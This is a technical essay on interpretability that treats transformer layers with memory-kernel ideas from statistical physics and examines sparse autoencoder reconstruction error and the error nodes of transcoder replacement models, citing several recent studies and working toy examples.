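Every layer of a transformer has its own weights, which is why *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls the map from layer to layer non-autonomous. The memory kernel therefore depends on which two layers it connects, not only on how far apart they are. For a model with 32 layers and a single resolved variable, the kernel consists of 496 separate numbers instead of one curve.

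A neural network also has few steps. A protein simulation provides millions of frames, so researchers can average along one trajectory. A pass through 32 layers is far too short for that, so they have to average over many texts instead.

The network has no equilibrium either. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) points out that layers act on the residual stream only by adding to it, so its length should grow with depth. The stream's statistics over the ensemble of texts therefore differ from layer to layer, and the second fluctuation–dissipation theorem doesn't apply in its usual form, so one has to estimate the memory and the noise separately.

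The state has to include all token positions because of attention, the part of each layer that carries information between positions. In the usual language models, attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so what happens at the last position cannot affect an earlier one and come back a few layers later. If we follow only the last position, the earlier ones are an outside influence. They contribute to the fluctuating term, and to memory only through correlations within the text. We do have to account for memory that passes through other positions when we follow features at several positions.

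### A model with two components

Venturi and Li work backwards from the output, but a researcher who follows readable quantities through a network works forwards. Let f be a resolved component of the residual stream and e an unresolved one. With a prime for the value after the next layer, suppose that

f′ = af + be

e′ = cf + de

Here a and d are the fractions of f and e that survive a layer, and b and c measure how strongly each acts on the other. Repeated substitution in the second equation gives e in terms of its starting value and the past values of f. Putting this into the first equation gives

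f(n+1) = a f(n) + bc [f(n−1) + d f(n−2) + d² f(n−3) + ...] + b dⁿ e(0)

These are the drift, memory and fluctuating terms. The memory weights are bc·dᵏ for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factors c, dᵏ and b play the same roles as the three factors in the linear systems of Wang and colleagues.

Memory fades when d lies between −1 and 1, but the exact value matters a great deal in a network with a few dozen layers. After ten layers, the factor d¹⁰ is about 0.000006 for d = 0.3 and 0.60 for d = 0.95.

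The memoryless approximation replaces all past values of f with the present one. With a = 1, b = 0.2, c = −0.2 and starting values f = 1 and e = 0, it gives f = 0.56 after ten layers when d = 0.3, close to the true value of 0.58. When d = 0.95, it gives practically zero after ten layers, but the true value is −0.29.

The unknown starting value of e matters in both cases. An error of 1 in e(0) shifts f after ten layers by 0.87 when d = 0.95 and by 0.18 when d = 0.3. In the second case the starting value has long since faded from e, but e acted on f during the first few layers, and the effect on f remains. A disturbance can therefore have a lasting influence on a network even if the memory is short.

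### Why skip connections might keep d near 1

Each layer adds its output to the stream. Engineers call this a *skip connection* because the old vector bypasses the layer's computation. For the unresolved component, this makes d = 1 + r, where r is the layer's response along e to one unit of e. If the layer doesn't respond to e, r is zero and e passes through unchanged. For d to be 0.3, the layer would have to cancel 70% of e.

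This suggests that d could easily stay near 1, and memory would then last through the whole network. That is inferred from the architecture rather than measured, and training may well produce layers that cancel much of what they receive.

The argument does hold for untrained networks. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the *Jacobian* of each layer, the matrix that gives the layer's response to small changes in its input. Its eigenvalues are the counterparts of d when there are many components. In an untrained copy of the language model OLMo 3 7B, the eigenvalues lie close to 1 at every layer after the first, and training spreads them out.

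An unresolved component may lose influence even if it persists unchanged. Each layer rescales the stream to a standard length before using it, so a component of constant size makes up a smaller share of the layer's input as the stream grows. In the two-component model, b would fall with depth while d stayed at 1.

### Errors that persist from layer to layer

If the unresolved part changed completely at each layer, one could treat it as fresh random noise. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, fitted an equation with such noise to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into passages of 50 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and followed the vector at the last position of each passage through the layers. They used a linear map, which rotates and stretches the whole cloud of vectors, to predict where a vector will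 be at a later layer, and Gaussian noise to represent the prediction error. As they stress, the real trajectories are deterministic, and the noise is there because the prediction uses only a linear map and one position.

Their equation has no memory term, but the clouds of vectors it simulated closely resembled the real ones over the few layers they show. The equation failed for an untrained network.

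But their own measurements cast doubt on the assumption that each layer adds fresh, independent noise. The variance of the error grows by about 20% per layer and depends almost entirely on the layer where the prediction ends. Independent errors would add up, so a prediction over ten layers would be much worse than a one-layer prediction ending at the same layer. A good match between clouds of vectors doesn't test for independence, because it doesn't track the errors of individual vectors.

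Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, tested independence more directly, on the small model Pythia-160M. For each of about 25,000 tokens, Quemy averaged the vectors at every position immediately before an occurrence of that token, which gives one path through the layers per token. The fitted equation uses 16 of the 768 dimensions and has a drift and a noise term. When Quemy simulated new paths with fresh noise at each layer, their spread was only 0.45 to 0.91 times that of the real paths. Quemy then gave each simulated path the whole sequence of errors from one real token, keeping the drift and the size of the noise the same. This brought the spread to between 0.93 and 1.19 times the real one at every layer except the last, where the final normalisation still halved it.

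The two-component model shows why persistence matters. If d is near 1, the term b dⁿ e(0) pushes f by nearly the same amount at every layer. Ten identical pushes add up to ten times one push, while ten independent pushes typically add up to only about three times. Quemy similarly explains that the errors contain information about which token it is, which a real path keeps but the simulation redraws at each layer.

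This is good evidence that errors persist, but they may not all come from a slow unresolved part. A fitted drift that is wrong in the same way at every layer also produces persistent errors, just as Mori's projection produces memory by fitting a line to −x³. Errors for a single text may also behave differently from those for Quemy's averaged paths, because at full width the nonlinear share of a layer's step is about 3% for the averaged paths but 17% for individual vectors.

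### Layers that cancel the previous layer's output

A more direct way to learn about d is to check whether layers remove what earlier layers have added. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the stream, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Over about 100,000 tokens, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2 in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern. Layers further apart did not cancel each other on average.

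The next layer responds to the previous one. When Patrawala and colleagues enlarged the previous layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, roughly in proportion. The pattern is learned during training, since in OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training and visible after 21%.

How much this shortens the memory depends on whether the cancellation repeats at every layer. If two neighbouring layers add vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second removes a fifth of the first. With d = 0.8 at every layer, only 11% would be left after ten layers. If only the next layer cancels anything, about 80% stays in the stream. On average, the cancellation looks more like a single deduction than an exponential decay.

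The average hides large differences between directions. Patrawala and colleagues used the Jacobian of Llama 3.1 8B to find the response r along the fifty directions in which the previous layer's output was strongest. For pairs of layers that cancel, r was most often near −1 or 0.5, so d was near 0 or 1.5. For pairs that don't cancel, r was mostly near 0, so d was near 1. An unresolved part could therefore disappear in one layer or last through many, depending on its direction.

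These values have two limitations. The fifty directions contain only a little over 15% of the variance of the previous layer's output, and r measures the response only along the same direction. A layer could remove a vector from one direction and add an equivalent one in another, which would preserve the information.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that each layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. A result in *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) makes the cancellation look less specific to the previous layer. The next layer's MLP, the part that processes each position separately, damps the previous layer's contribution less than it damps a contribution taken from that same previous layer at another token. In models whose neurons have gates, the neurons with closed gates do the damping, because a closed gate lets through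 a slightly negative value instead of zero.

If other foreign vectors also fade faster than a model's own, experiments that inject artificial disturbances will underestimate how long the real unresolved part lasts.

### A few directions out of thousands

Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers together, which shows how a small disturbance at the start of the network affects the end. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, but the disturbances that reach the end lie almost entirely in about seven directions. This figure is the *effective rank*, which counts directions according to their relative strength. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank fell from about 326 to about 42 during training, so the compression is mostly learned.

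The effective rank only compares directions with one another, so a low value doesn't show that nearly all the other directions fade. If a network enlarged seven directions a thousandfold and left the other 4,089 unchanged, the effective rank would be 7.1, even though d would be exactly 1 for almost every direction. The individual layers give better evidence of fading. In the middle layers of Llama, only 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues have a magnitude above 1, so most directions shrink there.

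About 98% of the eigenvalues are complex, so a disturbance rotates as it grows or shrinks, and a memory kernel could change sign with depth instead of fading smoothly.

Eigenvalues well below 1 don't guarantee a short memory either. For example, two unresolved components might each keep 0.3 of their value at every layer, while the first also adds five times its value to the second. A disturbance of 1 in the first component then gives the second a value of 5 after one layer, 3 after two and 1.35 after three. The value doesn't fall below the size of the original disturbance until the fourth layer. Venturi and Li's condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the memory in this example eventually fades even though the condition fails.

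One-way coupling of this kind is strong in trained transformers, especially in the early layers. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed it from Llama's Jacobians and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank rose from 7 to 45.

Their results also show that the argument from skip connections is most plausible in the later layers. In the first layers of Llama, each layer's own response makes up nearly all of the Jacobian, but in the later ones the unchanged copy of the input makes up a much larger part. A value of d near 1 is therefore more likely late in the network.

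Fernando and Guitchounts passed the last token's vector through each layer by itself, so their Jacobians leave out an important route, the influence of other positions. They also followed disturbances through the complete dynamics, in which resolved and unresolved parts act on each other. This can be misleading. In the two-component model with d = 0.3, a change in e(0) still affects f after ten layers even though the memory is short.

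Computing the memory kernel would first require choosing the resolved variables. One would then disturb the unresolved part and, after each layer, remove whatever the resolved variables can express before passing on the rest. For small disturbances, this means multiplying the matrices QJ instead of the Jacobians alone, where J is a layer's Jacobian and Q is the projection that does the removal. The result would depend on which directions the chosen variables leave out. Neither Fernando and Guitchounts nor Patrawala and colleagues did this calculation.

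## The reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders offer one way of choosing resolved variables for a language model. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x, often the residual stream at one layer and position, and rebuilds it from a few entries of a large dictionary. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form as

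z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z is that feature's strength. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. In *TopK* autoencoders it keeps the k largest values, and in *JumpReLU* autoencoders it keeps every value above a learned threshold. Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b to minimise the average squared length of the error, e = x − x̂, and many versions add a penalty on active features. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, public autoencoders have between about 16,000 and a million features, often with about 60 active at once.

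The next layer of the network still receives the reconstruction error e. One could ignore this error, or treat it as a fluctuating term and replace it with a noise model. Whether a noise model is reasonable depends first on how the error is related to the features.

### Why the autoencoder is not a projection

An orthogonal projection, such as keeping two coordinates of a vector and dropping the third, is linear, and its error is perpendicular to everything it keeps. A sparse autoencoder has more features than the activation has dimensions, so its features together can usually express any activation, and projecting onto all of them would leave no error. The error exists because the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, and which ones it uses depends on the activation.

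That choice makes the encoder nonlinear. For example, suppose an encoder has three features in a plane, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and only the feature that best matches x is active. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) each match a direction exactly, so their errors are zero. Their sum, (1, 1), best matches the third direction, with a strength of 1.4, so the reconstruction is (0.84, 1.12) and the error is (0.16, −0.12). If the map were linear, the error of the sum would also be zero.

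Zwanzig's conditional expectation is the closer match, with the feature strengths z as the resolved variables. The autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ is a linear function of z that approximates the average of all activations x with the same z. Any difference between x̂ and that average depends only on z, so it belongs in the drift term. Only the difference between x and the average can belong to the fluctuating term.

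*PolySAE* (2026) suggests why the reconstruction might differ from the conditional expectation. A "coffee" feature and a "star" feature may both be active in a text about Starbucks, and the activation may then include a direction that is not the sum of the two features' directions. *PolySAE* therefore adds interactions between features to the decoder, which brings the reconstruction closer to the conditional expectation.

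### What training guarantees

Part of what a fluctuating term needs comes from training. Hold the encoder fixed and choose W_dec and b_dec to minimise the average squared error. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

⟨e z_i⟩ = 0 for every feature i, and ⟨e⟩ = 0

The error is then uncorrelated with every feature strength, which is the orthogonality condition of Mori's projection. Real autoencoders meet this condition only approximately, because training may stop early and a penalty on feature strengths makes the features too weak (*shrinkage*).

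One measurement suggests that the average of e·x̂ is close to zero for modern autoencoders. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) calculated the factor by which to rescale the reconstructions to minimize the error. This factor is 1 only if the average is zero. It was close to 1 for their own autoencoders and for those of Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models.

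A reconstruction error can be uncorrelated with every feature and still be completely predictable from the features, like the remainder that Mori's projection leaves from x³. Suppose two features are independently on or off, each half of the time, and the activation contains an extra vector c whenever both are on. The best linear decoder adds half of c for each active feature and always subtracts a quarter of c. The error is +c/4 when both features are on or both are off, and −c/4 when only one is on. It has zero correlation with each feature, but the two features together determine it exactly. Replacing it with random noise would therefore discard information that the features provide.

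### How much of the error the activation predicts

Engels and colleagues studied the error in the most detail. They used Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with public autoencoders for each. They took 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each and dropped the first 200 positions of every text, because early tokens are easier for autoencoders to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fit linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

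A regression on the activation x explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error. Token identity, the number of active features and the length of x were much worse predictors, except in the first few layers, where token identity was a better predictor than x. Autoencoders of different sizes also reconstructed the same tokens poorly, so the errors of a small autoencoder predicted those of a larger one.

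A second regression predicted the error vector itself and explained between 15% and 72% of it. Engels and colleagues call the predicted part *linear error* and the rest *nonlinear error*. Larger dictionaries had less linear error. But at the middle layers they studied most closely, the nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of the activation's variance for a fixed number of active features. At the other layers they examined, it fell somewhat as dictionaries grew.

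They suggest that linear error consists mainly of features that the dictionary has not learned yet, along with any dense component of the activation that no small set of features can express. Nonlinear error would then come mostly from the autoencoder's own mistakes. Several tests compare the two parts:

- If an error is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, a linear regression on x should predict its squared length well. For instance, if each feature is either absent or present with a fixed strength s_i, the dot product of the error with the sum of all s_i d_i, where d_i is the feature's direction, is exactly the squared length. The length of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict than that of the linear error.
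- New autoencoders trained on each part left 59% of the nonlinear error's variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear error. The features learned from the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability.
- Adding either part back to the reconstruction repaired the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part.
- A slower but better method of choosing the active features and their strengths, with the dictionary unchanged, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

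The two parts clearly differ, but a gap of 5 percentage points is a difference of degree. The third test matters most for deciding whether the nonlinear part can be discarded as harmless. In that test, the nonlinear part does as much damage relative to its size as the linear part.

### The activation is not the features

These regressions predict the error from x, which includes the unresolved part, but what matters in the Mori–Zwanzig equation is how much the resolved variables predict. For example, if a vector has two uncorrelated coordinates and only the first is kept, the error is the second coordinate. A regression on the whole vector predicts this error perfectly, while a regression on the first coordinate predicts none of it. The fluctuating term is always a function of the full state, so predictability from x is not evidence against treating the error as noise.

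Even an error that was random with respect to the features would look predictable in this kind of regression. If the error makes up a share q of the variance along one direction in activation space and is uncorrelated with the reconstruction, then regressing e on x explains exactly a share q of the error's variance, because x contains e. So if an autoencoder misses 60% of the variance along that direction, its error there is 60% predictable from x. As the autoencoder improves, q falls and so does the predictability. Engels and colleagues found this trend both for larger dictionaries and for more active features.

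The same calculation suggests another possible explanation for the constant nonlinear error. The part of e that the regression doesn't explain has q(1 − q) of the activation's variance. As q falls from 0.6 to 0.4, this fraction stays between 0.24 and 0.25, while the error itself shrinks by a third. Engels and colleagues found this parabola when they built artificial activations from random vectors and hid some of the vectors to imitate an imperfect dictionary. They concluded that random vectors are a poor model of real features.

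Using an autoencoder's own reconstructions as artificial activations gave better results. The estimates of the dense component and of the autoencoder's mistakes then correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90. The two tests probably differ because of where the missing features lie. If missing and learned features occupy separate directions, q is 0 or 1 in each direction and q(1 − q) is zero. If they share directions, a nonlinear remainder appears even when the autoencoder makes no mistake. Real activations may well contain both cases, so it is hard to tell how much of the constant part is a true lower limit on the error.

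Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the score for the error vector is an average over coordinates with different variances, so a score of 50% does not mean that the regression explains half of the total error. They also note that the remainder is only what one linear predictor misses, and need not consist of nonlinear features.

### What the features predict

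Engels and colleagues found that x̂ explained 50% of the nonlinear error for a Gemma 2 9B autoencoder with 16,000 features. This seems to answer the Mori–Zwanzig question directly, but they warn that it may be misleading. They obtained the nonlinear error by subtracting x̂ and the linear prediction from x, which makes the error partly a function of x̂.

In the single-direction calculation, the nonlinear error equals (1 − q)e − q x̂, apart from constants, and x̂ explains a share q of it even though x̂ predicts nothing about e. For this autoencoder, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, which corresponds to a q of about one half. A figure of 50% could therefore be misleading, because one would expect roughly that value even if the reconstruction contained no linear information about the error.

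Gemma Scope has separate autoencoders for the residual stream at layer 19 and for the outputs added to it between layers 19 and 20. Regressions on their reconstructions explained 6% to 10% of the total error at layer 20, and 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. If the features of these earlier components count as resolved variables, the part of the error they predict belongs in the drift or memory term, not in the noise.

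These percentages are small, but they are minimum estimates because the regressions were linear, used one earlier component at a time and looked only one layer back. It is not known whether the error satisfies Zwanzig's condition or only Mori's weaker one, because none of these regressions predicts e from z with a flexible method, such as a neural network. Doing so and measuring how much of e remains unpredicted would settle the question at a single layer.

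### Are the errors worse than random?

A noise model must also affect the rest of the network as the real error does. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in the small language model GPT-2 with their reconstructions. This changed the next-token probabilities much more than moving each activation the same distance in a random direction did. Gurnee called the errors "pathological" because they seemed to move activations in especially harmful directions.

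Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the comparison with random vectors that better match real activations. Gurnee's random vectors were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Much of the length of Gurnee's vectors therefore lay along directions in which activations hardly vary, and the model responds weakly to changes in those directions. Lee and Heimersheim instead drew pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations and used the difference within each pair. They also tried the difference between two real activations from other texts.

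An earlier attempt at a fairer baseline moved each activation towards another one, which does extra damage because it subtracts some of the original activation. The new baselines avoid this by using two vectors unrelated to the original.

With either of them, the gap largely disappeared. At layer 6, autoencoders with different numbers of active features did about as much harm as the matched random vectors. The agreement varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. Their result removes most of the reason for calling the errors pathological, but it concerns averages over about two million tokens in one small model, so the errors could still differ from random vectors on individual texts.

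The reply also does not apply to every kind of autoencoder. *End-to-end* autoencoders are trained to preserve the model's output as well as, or instead of, the activation. Their errors are large, but Lee and Heimersheim found that moving an activation along them had little effect up to a distance of about 50, after which the effect rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. Random vectors of the same length as these errors would therefore do too much harm.

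### What a noise model would need

The dispute shows that the noise needs a realistic covariance. It should match the covariance of the errors, which can differ greatly from that of the activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of several models, nearly all the activation variance lies in a single direction. This variance comes from *massive activations*, a few enormous values that appear mainly at certain tokens. In GPT-2 this direction has 97% of the variance, but autoencoders reconstruct it so well that it contributes less than 0.3% of the error. Noise with the covariance of these activations would therefore lie almost entirely in a direction that has almost none of the real error.

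The size of the noise would also have to vary by token, since some tokens are consistently harder to reconstruct. A fixed size would add too much noise to the easy tokens and too little to the hard ones. Engels and colleagues could predict the size of the error well from x, but a noise model would have to predict it from the features. The number of active features, one summary of them, predicted it poorly.

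Nor should anyone expect noise to improve the reconstruction of a particular text. If ε is random noise with zero mean, the same mean square as e and no correlation with it, then

⟨‖x − (x̂ + ε)‖²⟩ = ⟨‖e − ε‖²⟩ = 2⟨‖e‖²⟩

so adding the noise doubles the mean squared distance from the true activation. What it can do is make the activations statistically more realistic. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, as one would expect if the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction and about a fifth of the squared length is missing. Noise of the right size restores that length. As with the particle on springs, the noise can give correct statistics over many runs without predicting any one of them.

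Matching lengths and covariances may still not be enough. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from autoencoder features. Real activations are surrounded by a *plateau*, a region where small disturbances barely change the model's output. The artificial ones lacked these plateaus, even when they matched statistical and geometric properties of real combinations of features. A network may therefore respond differently to x̂ plus noise than to a real activation, even if the two look alike by simple measures. One could test this directly by running the rest of the network on many activations of the form x̂ + ε and comparing the spread of its outputs with the spread for real activations that have similar features.

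### Changing what the error contains

The error also depends on the training text. O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 20 of Gemma 2 using only medical text, about 195,000 questions and answers containing 50 million tokens. On medical text, these autoencoders explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope autoencoders, which were trained on a broad mixture of text. Features for subjects such as infectious mononucleosis replaced features for common words like "often".

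The remaining error was smaller and less linearly predictable from x. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the medical autoencoders had captured the main linear features and left a more purely nonlinear remainder. That may be right, but any reduction in q lowers linear predictability, so the measurement doesn't show that the remaining error is different in kind. The improvement does show that much of the ordinary error on medical text comes from limited room in the dictionary. It also means that a noise model fitted to one kind of text may be wrong for another, just as a conditional expectation depends on the ensemble.

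Another approach removes what an earlier layer predicts before looking for features. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) choose several layers and fit a linear map plus a constant from each chosen layer to the next. They train the later layer's autoencoder only on r, the part of the activation that this map does not predict. To rebuild the later activation, they apply the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and add the reconstructed r.

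This gives the error a simple rule of its own. If A is the matrix of the map, then

e(later) = A e(earlier) + (r − r̂)

The old error passes through the map, and the autoencoder adds a new one. If the new errors were independent of one another, the total error would be coloured noise, and e would play much the same role as the force R that represented the bath of springs. It is an open question whether the new errors are independent, and the method was not designed to make them so.

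On four chosen layers of Pythia-1.4B, the new autoencoders explained 78% to 86% of the activations' variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary ones. Yet when Poduval and colleagues replaced all four layers with reconstructions made from the original activations, the new autoencoders preserved the model's predictions better at every sparsity level. With 320 active features, they raised the model's loss only from 2.26 to 2.40. When each layer instead received input altered by the earlier replacements, ordinary autoencoders did better with very few active features, and the new ones did better with 160 or more. The variance of the error is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects the model's predictions.

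*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models that generate output by removing noise in steps. The linear map alone explained 67% of the variance at later steps, and adding the reconstructed remainder raised this to 76%, so the features recovered less than a third of the variance that the map had missed. In both methods, the linear map acts on whole activations during training, so it also carries the unresolved part forward, unlike a drift term that depends only on the features.

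### Where the remaining error comes from

Different explanations of the error would call for different noise models, and several explanations may be true at once. A Gaussian model is least suitable for error caused by missing features, because a rare feature that the dictionary lacks adds nothing to the error on most texts and a large vector on a few. Features can be missing even when reconstruction is good. In a test with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. According to Shi and colleagues, almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

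A dense component of the activation would suit a Gaussian model much better. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that the error falls with dictionary size as a power law plus a constant, and suggested that the constant comes from unstructured parts of the activation. According to Shi and colleagues, Gao's group supported this with autoencoders trained on pure Gaussian data. By their fitted exponents, a dictionary ten times larger would reduce the error by only about 9% for Gaussian data, compared with 45% for GPT-2 activations. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the fit by Engels and colleagues levels off at about 19% of the variance. Shi and colleagues stress that this is an extrapolation beyond the largest dictionary measured and does not prove that any error is irreducible.

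Curved features are a third possibility. Language models represent some concepts, such as the days of the week, on a circle, while a dictionary contains only straight directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines whether larger dictionaries might use their extra features to approximate such shapes more closely instead of capturing missing features.

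In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) studied 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They measured how curved the activations are and how many independent directions they vary in locally. These measures predicted better than layer depth alone how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows, even for blocks of layers left out of the fit. The researchers then trained autoencoders on 150 artificial shapes. The number of independent directions mainly determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature best predicted the error at the largest dictionary size. Autoencoders reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly.

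This is good evidence that curvature contributes to the error at realistic sizes, but not that it sets a permanent limit. For example, if a circle of radius 1 is reconstructed with one of N evenly spaced directions active, the error is at most sin(π/N), which falls from 0.31 for 10 directions to 0.03 for 100. Shi and colleagues note that curvature alone does not establish a lasting floor, and Zaher and colleagues describe their floor as an error that shrinks slowly over the range of trainable sizes.

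The error on the circle can also meet Zwanzig's condition without resembling Gaussian noise. If the active feature has strength z, the point on the circle lies a distance √(1 − z²) to one side of the feature's direction or the other. When both sides are equally likely, the average error for that z is zero, as a fluctuating term requires. But z determines the size of the error exactly and leaves only its sign unknown, so the right noise model takes the values +√(1 − z²) and −√(1 − z²) with equal probability.

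Massive activations affect how one measures the error more than what causes it. Delisle and Tan found that autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Someone who looked only at the first figure would conclude that almost nothing was left to model.

Delisle and Tan also found that the resolved variables can change from one training run to the next. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no close match in an autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The dominant direction causes the difference, because an autoencoder can build it from many combinations of features whose other components cancel. When they removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top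 50 features recurred in the affected models, but only 44% to 68% of features recurred across whole dictionaries. Since the error is what a particular dictionary fails to reconstruct, a noise model fitted to one autoencoder may not be right for another trained on the same activations.

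## Replacement models and their error nodes

A sparse autoencoder describes the activation at one layer, but not how the network computes the next activation from it. Much of that computation happens in the MLPs, where thousands of neurons each apply a nonlinear function to a different weighted sum of the residual stream's components. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that an autoencoder feature typically combines many neurons, so tracing one through an MLP can produce a circuit too large to analyse. They instead use a *transcoder*, a network that predicts an MLP's output from its input using only a few active features. Replacing the MLP with the transcoder leaves only one nonlinear step, which sets the strength of each feature.

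### From transcoder to replacement model

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature at one layer contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream that the MLP at layer ℓ receives, and y(ℓ) the MLP's output. Then

a(ℓ) = σ(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + ... + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

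The vector a(ℓ) lists the feature strengths at layer ℓ, most of them zero, and σ is the JumpReLU function, also used in autoencoders. The matrix W(k→ℓ) gives the contribution of layer k's features to the output at layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error of ŷ, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features.

Ameisen and colleagues built replacement models for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The research model's largest transcoder had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Haiku's had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from several organisations have since replicated and extended this work.

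Replacing every MLP output with ŷ gives a *replacement model*, in which attention still runs as usual. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases. The test used only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens.

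An error of 11.5% is so damaging partly because it accumulates across layers. A wrong output at layer 3 changes the input to layer 4, whose transcoder then makes its own error on an input unlike those it was trained on.

### An exact match on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* to study a single prompt. They run the original network on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the factors that rescale the residual stream, and the error e(ℓ) = y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ) at every layer and token position. They then hold the patterns and factors fixed and add the recorded errors back as constants, called *error nodes*, so that every activation and output matches the original network's exactly.

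The match holds by construction, so even a transcoder that always returned zero would match just as well, with error nodes equal to the entire MLP outputs. The generalised Langevin equation is exact in a similar way. Its fluctuating term F(t) is specific to one initial state of the unresolved part, just as the error nodes are specific to one prompt.

The analogy fails when someone intervenes. In the spring model, the same F(t) would still be exact after a push to the particle halfway through a run, because the memory term includes the springs' response to the push. An error node has no accompanying memory term. It feeds into later features but receives no input from earlier ones, so it stays the same however much they change.

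Suppose an MLP computes y = x² and the transcoder gives ŷ = 2x. At x = 3 the output is 9 and the reconstruction is 6, so an error node of 3 makes the match exact. If x rises to 4, the true output is 16, but the local model keeps the error node at 3 and gives 8 + 3 = 11. It reproduces only 2 of the 7 units of change because the true error has grown from 3 to 8. The error here is a function of x alone, so none of it is noise.

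Ameisen and colleagues measured how much this matters by disturbing features in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement, with attention patterns frozen in both. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancy grew over further layers, and the sizes of the responses diverged more than their directions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen rescaling factors cause much of the difference in size. Apart from the effect of freezing these factors, the discrepancy comes from changes in the true errors, which the constant error nodes leave out. Error nodes therefore contain some drift and memory as well as any fluctuating term.

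This may also help explain why setting a feature to zero often has too little effect on the model's output, so that they have to set it to a negative multiple of its original strength instead. They suspect that features capture only part of each mechanism. If the error contains more of the same signal, removing the feature leaves the rest of that signal in place.

The local model is still informative. Over 20 prompts, its estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model.

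Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the Jacobian of an MLP with that of a transcoder trained on it. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, their cosine similarity was about 0.3. The error's Jacobian is the difference between the two. Even if the transcoder were rescaled to make this difference as small as possible, its squared norm would be about 91% of that of the MLP's Jacobian, so nearly all of the response to a small input change in an arbitrary direction would be in the error.

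The two results are compatible, although they come from different models. A transcoder with 47 active features can respond to at most 47 of the 2,560 directions in this model's residual stream, and the Jacobian comparison counts every direction equally. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the network through its features, which affects directions the transcoder represents relatively well.

### How much influence passes through the errors

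In the local replacement model, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and error nodes. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as edges leading to the predicted token. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives exact definitions of the scores.

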